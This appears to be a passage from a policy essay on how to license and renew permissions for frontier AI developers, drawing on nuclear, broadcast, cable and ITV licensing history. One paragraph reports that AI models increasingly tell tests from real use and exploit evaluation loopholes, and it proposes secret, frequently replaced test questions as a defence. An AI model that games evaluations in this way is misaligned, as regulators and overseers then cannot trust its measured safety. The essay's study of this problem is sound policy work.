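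Neither "reasonable assurance" nor "substantial evidence" sets a numerical threshold. The NRC uses guidance to make its "reasonable assurance" standard predictable. The NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications* explains that one guidance report evaluates programmes for managing ageing, and that an applicant can rely on the report if its own programme is consistent with it. The NRC's *License Renewal Progress* describes a tiered approach, introduced in 2024 with the aim of finishing reviews in 18 months. Staff adjust how closely they look at each part of an application, partly according to whether it follows the guidance.

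An AI regulator could publish a similar catalogue of accepted safeguards, but it would go out of date faster than one for pipes and cables, because a working misuse filter can fail as soon as someone publishes a way around it. The catalogue would have to specify how to retest safeguards as well as which ones to install.

### The case for judging each developer alone

Developers can plan around a fixed standard. In 1993 the NRC's commissioners called for a predictable and stable renewal process so that plant owners could decide whether to apply without worrying about how the rules might turn out. Similarly, an AI developer may be deciding whether to build a data centre that it will use for several licence terms. It can estimate its chance of passing a published test much better than its chance of beating a competitor whose next model it hasn't seen. But a developer that knows the standard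 also knows the least it must do to pass, so predictability is worth having only if the standard is strict enough.

A fixed standard also makes it easier to treat companies equally. A, B and C would face the same limit, regardless of which entered the market first. Reactors are an imperfect comparison here, because each plant has its own licensing basis. C could enter the market by meeting the limit, without having to displace A or B. The cost of testing would still be a greater burden for a small newcomer, but the regulator could reduce it by running some of the tests itself.

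Under a fixed standard, the regulator also doesn't have to rank companies. B has fewer severe failures than A overall, but suppose more of B's involve weapons and more of A's involve computer break-ins. To call either company safer, the regulator would have to decide how many break-in failures are as bad as one weapons failure. With a fixed standard, it can set a separate limit for each kind of harm and refuse any developer that exceeds one. It still has to make hard judgments about the limits, but it makes them before it knows which company they will hurt.

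The strongest reason for a fixed standard is that it lets the regulator refuse every developer. If A's rate were 2.5, B's 2.2 and C's 3.0, a contest with no minimum standard would give the permission to B, while a fixed limit of 2.0 would exclude all three. In broadcasting, the worst result of a contest was a bad television station. Being able to refuse everyone matters more for AI, because even the best available model might be too dangerous.

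A regulator may find this power hard to use when millions of people depend on the products. The NRC suspended all final renewal decisions after a federal court found in June 2012 that it had not properly assessed the environmental effects of storing spent fuel. Its list shows no first renewals between the end of May 2012 and October 2014. But owners that had applied in time could keep their reactors running, which made the pause much easier to bear. A refusal that took every frontier model off the market would be a far harder decision, and the reactor record contains no example of such a refusal.

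### How a fixed standard fails, and some remedies

A fixed standard may become outdated before the regulator revises it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its environmental rules for renewing reactor licenses in 1996 and aimed to review them every ten years. It began the first review in 2003, as planned, but paused it for two years because staff were busy with other licensing work, including 16 renewal reviews. According to the Government Accountability Office, the revision was still unfinished in March 2013. The NRC completed it later that year, but in 2022 its commissioners ruled that the revised rules didn't cover second renewals, although staff had already relied on them for several. The NRC extended the rules to second renewals in August 2024.

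This history shows that scheduling revisions, the usual remedy, isn't enough to keep a standard current. The people who should have been updating the standard were busy applying the old one. An AI regulator could assign updating and applying the standard to different staff. It could also limit all renewals to six months whenever a revision is overdue, so that licensees would want the revision finished too.

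The NRC did better with its safety guidance, which it issued in 2001 and revised in 2005 and 2010. It also published interim updates and expected staff to raise new problems with applicants before the guidance covered them. Even that would be slow for AI, where a developer may replace its model several times in a year. Mark and Scher see slow agency rulemaking as one of the largest obstacles to approval regulation. It is probably best to put the general test in law and the thresholds and test methods in guidance that the regulator can change quickly. This would make the requirements less predictable, but developers would have most of the predictability they need if the regulator announced each change a few months before it applied.

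Stale tests are a particular problem for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer's failure rate could therefore fall without its model becoming safer. The regulator should publish the limit and the kinds of harm it tests for, but keep the test questions secret and replace them often.

A fixed standard also gives developers no reward for doing better than it requires. B has cut its failures to 0.9 but gets the same permission as A. The regulator could grant a two-year term to any developer below 2.0 and a three-year term to any developer below 1.0. The standard would still be fixed, because no developer's term would depend on another's result. It is less clear whether a longer term is worth enough to change how much a company spends on safety.

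I think the worst danger for any regulator of a few large companies is setting the standard wherever the industry already stands. The regulator learns what is feasible from the companies it regulates, and it will be reluctant to choose a limit that most of them would fail. When the NRC revised its renewal rule in 1995, it received 42 responses, including 27 from licensees and 3 from public interest groups. All 27 licensees endorsed the industry trade association's comments. The revised rule was simpler than the old one and no longer required owners to identify each ageing mechanism. The changes may have been justified, but the balance of comments would have been much the same even if they weren't.

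To guard against this, the regulator should start from the harm it is willing to tolerate and publish how it got from there to the limit. It should also publish how many current licensees would fail. If the answer is none, the limit may still be right, but the regulator should have to explain why the industry happened to be safe enough already. (Setting the limit from the best performer's results would solve this problem in another way, but the standard would then be comparative.)

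Conditions and shortened terms also help, because a regulator that can only say yes or no will be tempted to set a limit that everyone passes. After its 2022 ruling, the NRC shortened the second renewals it had already granted to Turkey Point in Florida and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants*, the NRC left the renewals in effect but changed their end dates from the early 2050s to the early 2030s, when the first renewals would expire. This gave it time to redo the environmental review without closing any plants.

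Conditions on an approval are weaker when the regulator trusts the company to meet them later. Companies with accelerated drug approvals were often slow to finish the trials they had promised, and in 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a trial be under way before approval. An AI regulator should likewise require a developer to start fixing a problem before it gets a conditional renewal, and should not grant two conditional renewals in a row for the same problem. Otherwise the developer could keep renewing its permission without meeting the standard.

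### Deciding A's renewal

A's measured rate is 1.6, and the limit is 2.0. If the standard applies to the measured rate, and A's safeguards and safety case also pass, the regulator renews A's permission for the full term. It doesn't need to mention B or C in its decision. B will face the same limit when its term ends. C can apply at any time, but it will need test results from a finished model, because so far it has only promised a rate of 0.5.

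If A had met the limit but reported several incidents late, the regulator could renew with a condition on reporting, or for one year instead of two. If A's rate had been 2.5, A would have failed even though D's rate was 6.0. The regulator could still have given A's users time to move.

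## Comparing rivals at renewal: US broadcasting from 1945 to 1996

For half a century after *Ashbacker*, when a challenger applied for a licensee's frequency, the FCC had to hear the two together. It tried a series of rules for choosing between them. Challengers reacted quickly when the rules changed, but licensees almost always won.

Comparison was the official standard before *Ashbacker*. In 1928 the FCC's predecessor described the public interest in broadcasting as "a matter of comparative and not an absolute standard", because there were far fewer channels than people who wanted to broadcast. Judge Wright (1971) quoted that statement in *Citizens Communications Center v. Federal Communications Commission*, where his history of renewals shows how far practice had departed from it.

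### The first contests and the 1965 criteria

The FCC decided its first renewal contest in 1951, over Hearst's radio station WBAL. It preferred the challenger on two points, because the challenger's owners would run the station themselves and had fewer other media interests. Hearst's service had been acceptable but not outstanding. The FCC still renewed Hearst's licence, because it had seen how Hearst ran the station and could only guess how the challenger would.

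Newcomers rarely have a broadcasting record, so this reasoning left them almost no way to win. Gold (1980), in *The Recognition of Legitimate Renewal Expectancies in Broadcast Licensing*, found only one more decision in a renewal contest over the next 17 years, which the licensee also won.

The FCC also had trouble choosing among applicants for new stations. It had relied heavily on their plans for local live programmes, which it took as a sign that they would serve the community. In a sample of 35 cases from 1952 to 1965, the winners had promised on average to give 31.5% of their airtime to such programmes, but they delivered 11.8%. In 1965 the FCC issued a policy statement that gave more weight to facts about the applicants themselves. It set two goals, the best practicable service to the public and the widest spread of control over the media, and listed these criteria:

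- Diversification favoured applicants with few or no other media interests.
- Integration favoured applicants whose owners would work full-time in the station's management.
- Proposed programmes counted only if the applicants' plans differed substantially.
- An applicant's past broadcasting record counted only if it was unusually good or unusually poor.
- Efficient use of the frequency favoured, for example, a station that would reach more people.
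- Character covered past misconduct.

The FCC wrote the statement for new stations and expressly left renewals aside, but later that year it decided to apply the same criteria to the evidence in renewal contests. Ignoring an average record makes sense when the FCC is comparing applicants for an empty channel. At renewal, however, it deprived an ordinary licensee of its main argument, while any newspaper or second station the licensee owned still counted against it.

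### WHDH loses its channel

The owner of WHDH-TV, which broadcast on channel 5 in Boston, also owned a major newspaper and radio stations. When it applied to renew the station's license, three rivals applied for the channel, and in October 1963 the FCC ordered a joint hearing on all four applications.

The FCC decided the case in January 1969. WHDH gave 21% of its airtime to local programmes, but the FCC judged its record only average and gave it no credit. The FCC then based its comparison on diversification and integration, and WHDH was weaker on both. It awarded the channel to one of the rivals. According to Wright, this was the first time the FCC had replaced a licensee by applying comparative criteria at renewal.

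WHDH held only a four-month temporary licence because of its misconduct in earlier proceedings over the channel, and the appeals court that upheld the decision treated its case as unique. Other broadcasters were still alarmed, and a trade magazine ran the headline "$3 Billion in Stations Down the Drain".

Rivals noticed too. They had filed 11 competing applications in the seven years before the decision, according to Gold, and they filed 24 in the two years after it. In yearly terms the number rose more than sevenfold. The risk to any one station was still small, since in the first year challengers contested only eight of about 250 television renewals. (The two counts differ partly because several rivals can apply for the same channel.)

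Broadcasters turned to Congress for protection. Senator John Pastore introduced a bill under which the FCC would first judge the licensee alone and would accept competing applications only if it decided not to renew the license. More than 100 representatives and over 20 senators supported the bill. Citizens' groups told the Senate that it would keep minorities out of station ownership in most large communities. A *New York Times* article compared the bill to an election law that let nobody run for office until the incumbent had been impeached.

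### The 1970 policy and its rejection

Progress on the bill slowed, and in January 1970 the FCC adopted a version of it as a policy statement. Under the policy, a licensee that had given "substantial" service, without serious deficiencies, would keep its licence however good the challenger was. The FCC (1970) defined substantial service as solid and ample, in contrast to minimal service, which was just good enough to earn renewal when nobody else wanted the channel.

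A challenger could still file an application and try to prove that the licensee's service had been minimal. A hearing examiner who had no doubt that the service had been substantial was to rule for the licensee without going further. If the service had been minimal, a challenger that would serve the public well should win. The FCC refused to count any improvement that a licensee made after a challenger had filed, and it would not treat good service in the last year of a three-year term as decisive, because a licensee could otherwise have neglected its service until someone threatened its license.

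The FCC argued mainly that a broadcaster who expects to lose the licence despite good service has no reason to invest in that service, and may prefer to take quick profits. The FCC conceded that its policy would sometimes keep a solid station in place when a newcomer would have been better. It accepted this because it trusted proven performance more than promises.

Challenges to television licensees stopped. The FCC defended its policy that July in its *Policy Statement of Comparative Hearings Involving Regular Renewal Applicants* (1970). Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented and said he knew of no competing television application since January. There had still been none by June 1971, when Wright's court, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck the policy down.

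The court relied on the Communications Act, which, as interpreted in *Ashbacker*, guaranteed a challenger a "full hearing" on its own merits. Under the 1970 policy, a challenger could lose without one. Wright asked how a challenger could show that its application was better if the FCC would not consider it. The FCC argued that *Ashbacker* and the later cases concerned new stations, but the court had long applied them to renewals.

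Wright wrote for the court that superior past service should be "a plus of major significance" in a renewal contest. He urged the FCC to define superior service, since licensees that didn't know what would protect them might settle for mediocrity. The FCC considered defining it by the percentage of airtime given to certain kinds of programme, but later dropped the idea, partly because it feared that stations would add local programmes simply to reach the figure.

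Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result but added that Congress could make the change the FCC wanted by amending the statute. The 1970 policy failed because the FCC lacked the power to adopt it, so the case doesn't show that the policy was bad. A legislature writing an AI law would be free to enact a similar one.

### Renewal expectancy as one factor among several

After *Citizens*, the FCC had to compare licensees with challengers but could give extra weight, called renewal expectancy, to a licensee's past service. In two rulings on WESH-TV in Daytona Beach, Florida, the court considered how much extra weight was lawful.

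Cowles, the licensee, applied for renewal in October 1969, and Central Florida Enterprises applied for its channel in January 1970. Four things counted against Cowles:

- It had in effect moved its main studio from the Daytona Beach area to Winter Park, near Orlando, without permission.
- Five companies with the same parent had pleaded no contest to fifty counts of mail fraud over magazine subscriptions.
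- Its parent owned other radio and television stations.
- Central's owners planned to take a somewhat larger part in running their station.

The FCC renewed the licence by four votes to three, and in 1978 the court set that decision aside. In *Central Florida Enterprises, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Wilkey accepted that a good record is evidence of good future service. But he found that the FCC had not properly examined the points against Cowles or explained how it weighed them against the record. In practice, it had created a presumption that existing licensees win.

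The FCC reconsidered the case and reached the same result with better reasons. It now gave renewal expectancy more weight the better the station's record, with a strong preference for superior service, a weaker one for substantial service and none for minimal service. Cowles's service had been substantial. The FCC gave Central a slight advantage on integration and a clear one on diversification, but it held that these factors should matter less when one applicant has already proved itself. It gave little weight to the studio move, because Cowles had kept a studio near Daytona Beach and viewers there had lost little. It gave no weight to the fraud, because the companies involved shared no staff with the station. The FCC called the case close and renewed the licence.

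The court approved this method in July 1982. In *Central Florida Enterprises Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Wilkey (1982) accepted three reasons for renewal expectancy: a challenger might not deliver what it proposed, licensees would invest more in good service if that service helped them keep their licences, and treating everyone as a newcomer could restructure the industry haphazardly. All three had to benefit the audience, so the FCC shouldn't invoke renewal expectancy where refusing to renew a licence would do the public no such harm.

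This is the most defensible of the contest rules, but it depended on grades that nobody had defined. The FCC first called Cowles's record "superior" and later "substantial", with the same definition for both words. Wilkey listed fourteen terms that the parties had used for the record, including "solid", "above mediocre" and "not far above average", and asked what the FCC was comparing it with in each case. The weights had no units either, so a court could check that the FCC had discussed every factor but could not check the total.

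Wilkey was also troubled that no television licensee had ever lost a renewal contest. (He presumably left out WHDH because its licence was temporary.) He remarked that even the stations that challengers chose as weak were apparently "so good that they never need replacing". The FCC had recently ruled against a radio licensee on comparative grounds, for the first time since at least 1961.

### The integration criterion fails in court

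*Bechtel*, decided in 1993, was a contest for a new FM station in Selbyville, Delaware. It matters for renewals because the court struck down the integration criterion, which the FCC had also counted in Central's favour.

By then the FCC had turned integration into a score. For each owner who would work at the station, it calculated

10,000 × ownership share × (weekly hours ÷ 40)<sup>2</sup>

and added the results. A sole owner who promised to work 40 hours a week scored 10,000, and one who promised 36 hours scored 8,100. A lead of 1,250 points was "clear", and local knowledge or experience could not overcome it. A newcomer to both broadcasting and the town could therefore beat a veteran broadcaster who had always lived there, by promising four more hours of work a week.

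Susan Bechtel did not promise to work at her station and lost, although it would have reached 21% more people than the winner's. Judge Williams (1993), in *Susan M. Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission*, found almost nothing to support the FCC's preference for owners who promised to help run their stations, known as the integration criterion. In 28 years the FCC had gathered no evidence that stations run by their owners served the public better. It didn't know how long winners kept their promises to work at their stations. After one year it no longer required reports, and an owner could sell the station to someone who would never work there.

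Applicants had also learned to tailor their applications to the FCC's criteria. In one case, a general partner who had paid $10 for a 10% stake earned the company full credit because the FCC ignored the passive investors who held the rest. In Selbyville, wealthy retirees promised to move to small summer towns where they had no connections. The FCC defended the score as objective, but it usually accepted the promised hours without checking them, and it had no data to justify squaring them.

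The court held that the criterion was arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for an agency decision without adequate reasons. Williams also argued more generally that if a regulator starts rewarding a feature that good stations share, applicants will adopt or fake it, and it will no longer predict which stations will be good. The FCC froze its pending comparative cases in February 1994.

### What the contests cost

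Some contests lasted much longer than the licences at stake, which ran for three years in this period.

| Station | Contest | Outcome for the licensee |
|---|---|---|
| WHDH-TV, Boston | 15 years of disputes over the channel by 1969 | Lost |
| KHJ-TV, Los Angeles | Rival applied in 1965; court upheld the renewal in 1975 | Won |
| WESH-TV, Daytona Beach | Rival applied in 1970; court upheld the renewal in 1982 | Won |
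| 1110 kHz, Pasadena | 12 years before the FCC from 1962 | Already disqualified |

*The Federal Communications Commission and Comparative Broadcast Hearings*, a law review study, described the Boston dispute as the longest in FCC history up to then. In Los Angeles, the FCC took more than seven years after ordering a hearing to reach a decision, and by then the D.C. Circuit had found the delay unreasonable. The FCC then overruled its hearing examiner by a divided vote.

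The Pasadena case is the strongest evidence that the results were arbitrary. The FCC had already disqualified the licensee, so it only had to choose among newcomers. Judge Robinson reported in *Pasadena Broadcasting Company v. Federal Communications Commission* that the case produced eight opinions. The hearing examiner, the review board and the FCC itself each preferred a different applicant, for different reasons.

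Preparing and presenting an application for a station in a major market could cost $250,000 in 1969. Gold cites an FCC commissioner's estimate that the first stage of a hearing alone could cost $3.5 million. Rivals still applied because a station could be worth far more. When the FCC refused to renew three of RKO General's television stations in 1980, the press estimated that the company could lose $300 million, or about $100 million a station. A rival could rationally spend $3.5 million for a 4% chance of winning a station worth that much.

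High costs also let challengers profit without winning, because even a licensee sure of victory could save money by paying a rival to withdraw. The FCC's 1970 policy therefore barred challengers from recovering their expenses, except in extraordinary circumstances. That July, the FCC made an exception for a group that had challenged KNBC in Los Angeles before the policy changed. By 1990 the FCC was limiting settlement payments to discourage sham applications for new stations. It is unclear how many renewal challengers wanted a settlement, because they would have filed much the same papers as those who wanted the channel.

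### The 1996 repeal

Congress ended renewal contests in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, for applications filed after 1 May 1995. The new procedure is in section 309(k) of the Communications Act, which the U.S. Code's *Application for license* sets out in four paragraphs:

- Paragraph (1) requires the FCC to renew a licence if it makes three findings about the station's last term. The station must have served the public interest, the licensee must have committed no serious violations of the Act or the FCC's rules, and any other violations must not add up to a pattern of abuse.
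- Paragraph (2) gives the FCC options when a licensee falls short. It may refuse renewal, or renew on conditions, including for a shorter term.
- Paragraph (3) limits refusals. The FCC must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must find both that the licensee failed the test and that no mitigating factors justify a lesser penalty. It must then deny renewal, and only after that may it accept applications from others for the channel.
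- Paragraph (4) forbids the FCC, when it makes these decisions, to consider whether the public would be better off with a different licensee.

This is two-step renewal, essentially the procedure in Pastore's bill. The FCC first judges the licensee alone and considers rivals only if the licensee fails. Without paragraph (4), the FCC could refuse to accept a rival's application but still fail a licensee because it knew that someone better was waiting.

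The new test is probably easier than the 1970 one. In 1970 the FCC protected licensees from rivals only if their service was substantial, and it accepted that minimal service could also meet the public-interest standard. Under section 309(k), a licensee needs only to meet that standard and to have obeyed the rules. The test covers only the past record of the station concerned, so an AI regulator that copied it would need a further finding about the model the developer plans to offer next.

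Any party in interest, which can include a competitor or a citizens' group, may still petition the FCC to deny renewal. The petition must allege specific facts and support them with a sworn statement, and the FCC holds a hearing if there is a substantial and material question of fact. A rival can use the petition to report a licensee's violations, but not to argue that it would run a better station.

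Congress also changed the second step. Since 1997 the FCC has generally had to auction new commercial broadcasting licences when applications are mutually exclusive. If the FCC refused a renewal, qualified rivals would usually bid for the licence, so the FCC would not have to compare their merits.

Two-step renewal can protect a licensee under suspicion from competition for longer than one with a clean record. This weakness came to light before Congress adopted the process. In 1980, after finding RKO unfit to hold the three television licences, the FCC decided to investigate its fitness for thirteen others before accepting rivals' applications, warning that letting rivals take part would create a "procedural nightmare". Two would-be challengers pointed out that the wait would give this advantage to RKO, which had been under suspicion for years. Judge Ginsburg's decision in *New South Media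 Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982) stopped the FCC from shutting rivals out. Section 309(k) now allows such a wait and sets no deadline for finishing the first step, so a legislature copying it should add one.

### Two readings of the repeal

On one reading, Congress ended a procedure that had proved arbitrary and wasteful. The FCC had spent years on single cases, and its own officials couldn't agree on who should win. No evidence supported one of its main criteria. The public paid for all this, yet licensees nearly always kept their stations.

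On the other reading, Congress removed the main pressure on licensees. Contests can influence even a station that never loses one, because its owner will not want to give anyone a reason to challenge it. Wright cites a report by the US Commission on Civil Rights, which considered contests an effective way to get fairer hiring and programmes more sensitive to minorities. Contests also gave outsiders a possible way into an industry where, according to testimony in *Citizens*, racial minorities owned no more than a dozen of 7,500 broadcasting licences.

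The evidence better supports the first reading. The threat of a contest improves service only if bad stations are in more danger than good ones, and the danger depended only weakly on service. WHDH lost mainly because of its owners' other interests and their limited role in running the station, and Cowles spent more than twelve years defending a record that seven community leaders and three public officials had praised. The number of challenges changed sharply when the rules did, so licensees may well have felt the pressure, but nobody seems to have measured whether programmes improved as a result.

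The second reading is right that a fixed standard needs enforcement. The FCC had already weakened its own standard before 1996. *The Public Interest Standard in Television Broadcasting*, by the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters, reports that in the 1980s the FCC dropped requirements to keep programme logs, limit advertising and broadcast minimum amounts of public affairs programming. The FCC also made renewal virtually automatic through a short form, the "postcard renewal". Congress thus removed the contests when the remaining test required very little. The 1996 Act also raised the maximum term for television stations from five years to eight, as the FCC's *Broadcast License Terms* (1997) confirms, so licensees now face renewal less often.

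Little is known about how the new procedure has worked. The FCC does not seem to publish a count of the licensees it has refused since 1996. Without that count, and some measure of how many stations deserved refusal, we can't tell whether the first step catches bad licensees. Some old contests were still pending after the repeal, and the FCC (1998) had to adopt procedures for settling them because its power to hold auctions did not cover renewals. In a 2026 order the FCC set deadlines for informal objections and limited the number of replies, which will make objecting a little harder.

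### A against C under the 1982 and 1996 rules

Suppose again that the law caps the number of developers at two and that B holds the other permission, so C has to challenge A. A's measured rate is 1.6, under the limit of 2.0, and C promises a rate of 0.5.

Under the 1982 rule, the regulator hears A and C together and starts by grading A's record. Suppose it has announced that a rate up to 1.0 is superior, a rate above 1.0 and up to 1.7 is substantial, and a higher rate within the limit is minimal. A's record is substantial and earns a moderate preference. If the regulator had set the upper bound for substantial at 1.5, A would have earned no preference with the same results.

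The regulator then decides how far to believe C's promised rate, which is less than a third of A's. It also considers A's conduct. If A reported three incidents late, the regulator would ask whether the delays put anyone at risk, as the FCC asked whether Cowles's studio move had harmed viewers.

Finally, the regulator has to decide how much weight to give A's preference. If the preference lowers A's rate by 0.3 failures per 1,000 runs, A's 1.6 counts as 1.3, and C wins if the regulator expects C's real rate to be below that. If it lowers A's rate by 1.0, C's expected rate has to be below 0.6, which requires the regulator to believe C's promise almost completely. The 1982 rule doesn't specify the size of the reduction. Judging by how the FCC used the rule, A would probably keep its permission, but two careful regulators could reach opposite results from the same file.

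Under the 1996 rule, the regulator considers only whether A met the standard during its term, committed any serious violations, or showed a pattern of smaller ones. A's 1.6 is under the limit, and three late reports may or may not be a pattern. If they aren't, the regulator must renew. It can't accept C's application or mention the 0.5 in its decision. C could petition against renewal by presenting evidence of the late reports, but its own plans would be irrelevant.

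If A's rate had been 2.5, the regulator could renew A's permission for a shorter term on condition that A reduced the rate, or refuse after offering a hearing. C could apply only after a refusal. A's users might then wait a long time for a replacement, since C has no finished model to test. The regulator would need the power to let A keep operating under restrictions in the meantime, or to move its users to B.

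A legislature that found the 1996 rule too lenient could borrow the higher threshold from 1970. It could refuse renewal to any developer above 2.0, protect any developer at or below 1.2 from challenge, and allow rivals to challenge those in between. A, at 1.6, would have to compete with C, but could have avoided the contest by cutting its rate to 1.2. Licensees would have a clear target, and the regulator would have to compare promises with records only when a licensee had missed it.

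## Weighing a rival's promises against a licensee's record

When a newcomer challenges a licensee, the regulator has to compare a measurement with a forecast. A's existing models had 1.6 severe failures per 1,000 test runs, while C, which wants the permission, forecasts 0.5 for a model it hasn't finished. Economists have argued since the 1960s about how far a public authority can rely on promises like C's, mostly in the context of cable television.

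### Bidding for a monopoly

In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), the economist Harold Demsetz questioned whether regulators need to control prices in natural monopolies, industries that one company can serve more cheaply than several. The usual argument was that a lone supplier would overcharge. Demsetz answered that many companies could still compete to become that supplier. A city could invite bids for the franchise (the right to serve it) and choose the company that offered customers the lowest price. With enough bidders, the price would fall close to cost without regulation.

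The idea predates Demsetz. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, trace it to Edwin Chadwick, who proposed it in 1859 for railways, gas, water and burials. In 1972 the legal scholar Richard Posner urged cities to auction cable television franchises to whichever company promised subscribers the lowest rates.

Oliver Williamson and Victor Goldberg replied separately in 1976. Bids are easy to compare on price, but customers also care about quality and reliability, and bidders' promises about those can be hard to rank. A utility also has to build expensive equipment that is of little use elsewhere, so it will want a long contract. Nobody can foresee fifteen years of changes in cost and technology, so the city and the company will have to renegotiate after the other bidders have gone. To protect itself, the city needs audits, rules for adjusting prices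 and a way to settle disputes, which amount to most of the regulation that the auction was supposed to replace.

Williamson's evidence came from Oakland, California, which in 1970 invited bids to build and run a cable system for 15 years and promised the franchise to the company with the lowest monthly fee for basic service. The city left the price of the second tier of channels and yearly changes to the basic fee for later agreement, so a bidder could quote a very low basic fee and hope to recover the money elsewhere. Crocker and Masten describe the bidding as misleading and possibly deceptive, and report that the city and the winner then disagreed over price, quality and the construction timetable. The contract provided for damages and termination if the company built too slowly, but the city was unable or unwilling to take over the system and give it to someone else, so it had to either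 regulate the company or put up with it.

Demsetz was right that having few suppliers doesn't rule out competition, but as Williamson argued, competition before an award gives little protection afterwards. A regulator needs to know how often winning bidders behave as Oakland's did, and Williamson recognised that one city's experience couldn't show this.

### Promises and renewals in American cable television

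Robin Prager first studied 92 Massachusetts communities that awarded cable franchises between 1973 and 1981. Most awards attracted adequate competition, and the winners generally built on a reasonable timetable, gave reasonable service and did not raise prices unreasonably. She judged the experience "quite favorable".

For her next study, *Firm Behavior in Franchise Monopoly Markets* (1990), Prager asked local officials in 221 communities across the country about construction delays, service quality, responsiveness and serious disputes. She concluded that competition for franchises led companies to break some promises, but not severely. Officials were more satisfied with companies that ran more than twenty systems, which had a reputation to protect, and less satisfied where the community had awarded the franchise by competition.

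That last result is a concern for anyone who wants to run a contest. Companies that have to outbid each other may promise more than they can deliver, or officials who heard extravagant promises may be harder to please. Communities that expected trouble may also have been more likely to hold a competition. Crocker and Masten raise this general problem and also question the favorable conclusion. More than 20% of the communities reported major disputes, delays, mediocre service or other problems, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether regulation would have done better.

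In *Cable Franchise Renewals*, Mark Zupan (1989) tested whether licensees exploit their position when a franchise expires. If they did, cities renewing a franchise should get worse terms than cities taking bids for a first one. Zupan compared 59 renewal agreements with 66 first franchises from the same period and found significant differences in only two of six terms, the number of channels and the price of the leading pay tier. He attributed the similarity to companies' concern for their reputations, penalty clauses, cities' bargaining power and the threat that a city would run the system itself.

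Zupan is also the source of the figure that writers on franchising quote most often, seven replacements in 3,516. Neeman and Orosel (2004), in *Contestable Licensing*, describe the 3,516 as refranchising decisions during the 1980s, while Crocker and Masten describe them as cable communities nationwide. Cities replaced the licensee in 0.2% of cases if these were decisions, but the true rate could be higher if they were communities, because some may not have reached a renewal yet. It would probably still be low, since even with only 350 renewals the rate would be 2%.

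A low rate doesn't mean that renewal was a formality. Franchises close to expiry had noticeably worse terms for cities on price, channel capacity, community channels and fees than newly renewed ones, so licensees apparently improved their offers to keep their franchises. This is encouraging for an AI regulator because it suggests that a licensee can be pushed to make concessions at renewal even when a rival is unlikely to win. But part of the pressure came from the city's freedom to refuse renewal, which Congress restricted in 1984.

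Franchising has had mixed results outside cable. For much of the nineteenth century, American cities bought gas, water and tram services through franchises lasting 20 or 30 years and sometimes 50. They tried to specify price and quality in detail, found the contracts hard to adapt and monitor, and moved to looser agreements that council committees or arbitrators could adjust. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* reports that London Underground had none of Oakland's problems with its thirty-year contract to run and renew its electricity network.

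Oakland therefore looks more like a bad case than a typical one. Still, local officials could see whether a cable company had laid its cables and whether the picture was clear. A developer's promise about severe failures is much harder to check, so the cable studies probably make promises look more reliable than they would be in AI.

### The British television awards of 1991

If promises are easy to make, a regulator could ask for cash bids instead. Neeman and Orosel argue that contests over promised terms can select companies that promise excellent service and then provide poor service. In their model, a rival can bid for the licence at any time, the licensee can counter-bid, and the higher bid wins. The regulator uses its judgment only when the bids are equal, keeping a licensee that has served well and replacing one that hasn't.

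A company that cuts quality earns more each year but soon loses its licence, so the licence is worth less to it than to a company that serves well. If good service earns £10 million a year indefinitely, the licence is worth £200 million at 5% interest. If poor service earns £15 million but loses the licence after one year, the licence is worth about £14 million. The company that intends to serve well can therefore outbid the one that plans to cut quality.

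Neeman and Orosel prove this only for companies that follow what they call simple strategies, and they find other equilibria in which quality stays low. Their model also assumes that the regulator and rivals can see the quality of service, even if they couldn't prove it in court, but a dangerous flaw in an AI model may be invisible to everyone, including its developer, until someone exploits it.

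Britain considered both promises and money when it awarded the licences for ITV, its main commercial television network. Applicants submitted programme plans and sealed bids for an annual payment. The Independent Television Commission (ITC) first judged whether each applicant's plans were good enough and whether the applicant could maintain the service for the whole ten-year licence. Its staff judged the plans without knowing the amounts bid. Section 17 of the *Broadcasting Act 1990* then required the ITC to choose the highest bidder among those that passed, except in exceptional circumstances, mainly when a rival's service would be exceptionally good.

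The ITC received 40 applications for 16 licences by May 1991 and announced the winners in October. Twelve of the existing companies won and four lost.

| Licence | Losing licensee's bid | Winner's bid | Why the licensee lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| London weekdays | Thames, £33m | Carlton, £43m | Outbid |
| National breakfast | TV-am, £14m | Sunrise, £35m | Outbid |
| South and South-East England | TVS, £60m | Meridian, £37m | ITC doubted it could maintain its service |
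| South-West England | TSW, £16m | Westcountry, £8m | ITC doubted it could maintain its service |

Largely because of the thresholds, the highest bidder lost in eight of the 13 contested regions and time slots. London Weekend Television kept its licence with a bid of £7.6 million against a rival's £35.4 million, and Granada kept its own with £9 million against £35.3 million. TVS and TSW lost because they had bid so much that the ITC didn't believe they could also pay for their programmes.

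Thames lost to Carlton despite a long record that the ITC's chief executive singled out for praise. According to The Media Leader, the ITC's chairman, George Russell, implied that the two companies' plans were of similar quality, so Carlton's extra £10 million decided the matter. The ITC had set out to treat newcomers and licensees alike, which was fair to newcomers but meant comparing the plans without regard to either company's past. A newcomer that knows what the regulator likes can also copy it from the licensee's listings. Guests at a Royal Television Society lunch years later heard that Carlton had used copies of a listings magazine, the *TV Times*, to help devise its schedule.

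The Media Leader's *TV Franchise Winners* lists a cash bid of £2,000 from Central, the Midlands licensee, which had no challenger. The bid reflected how well Central had guessed its rivals' intentions and had nothing to do with the licence's value or the quality of Central's programmes. Some of the winning bidders struggled financially after the licences began in 1993.

For AI, one advantage of a threshold followed by an auction is that a rival can't get past the threshold by offering more money. If the regulator had a single place to fill and several developers were clearly safe enough, an auction would be a quick way to choose. But it would reward the developer that expected to make the most money from its models, and money paid to the treasury couldn't be spent on testing and security. The ITC had the same worry about spending on programmes, and it had to read each company's business plan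 to decide whether its bid was too high.

### Two American statutes on renewal

Congress dealt with the problem differently for cable systems and for dams. A cable operator that follows the formal renewal procedure in 47 U.S.C. 546 has its proposal judged on its own merits. The city, or whichever local body granted the franchise, considers four questions:

- Has the operator substantially complied with the law and the material terms of its franchise?
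- Has its service, including signal quality, handling of complaints and billing, been reasonable in light of the community's needs? (The city has to leave aside the mix and quality of the programmes.)
- Does it have the financial, legal and technical ability to provide what it proposes?
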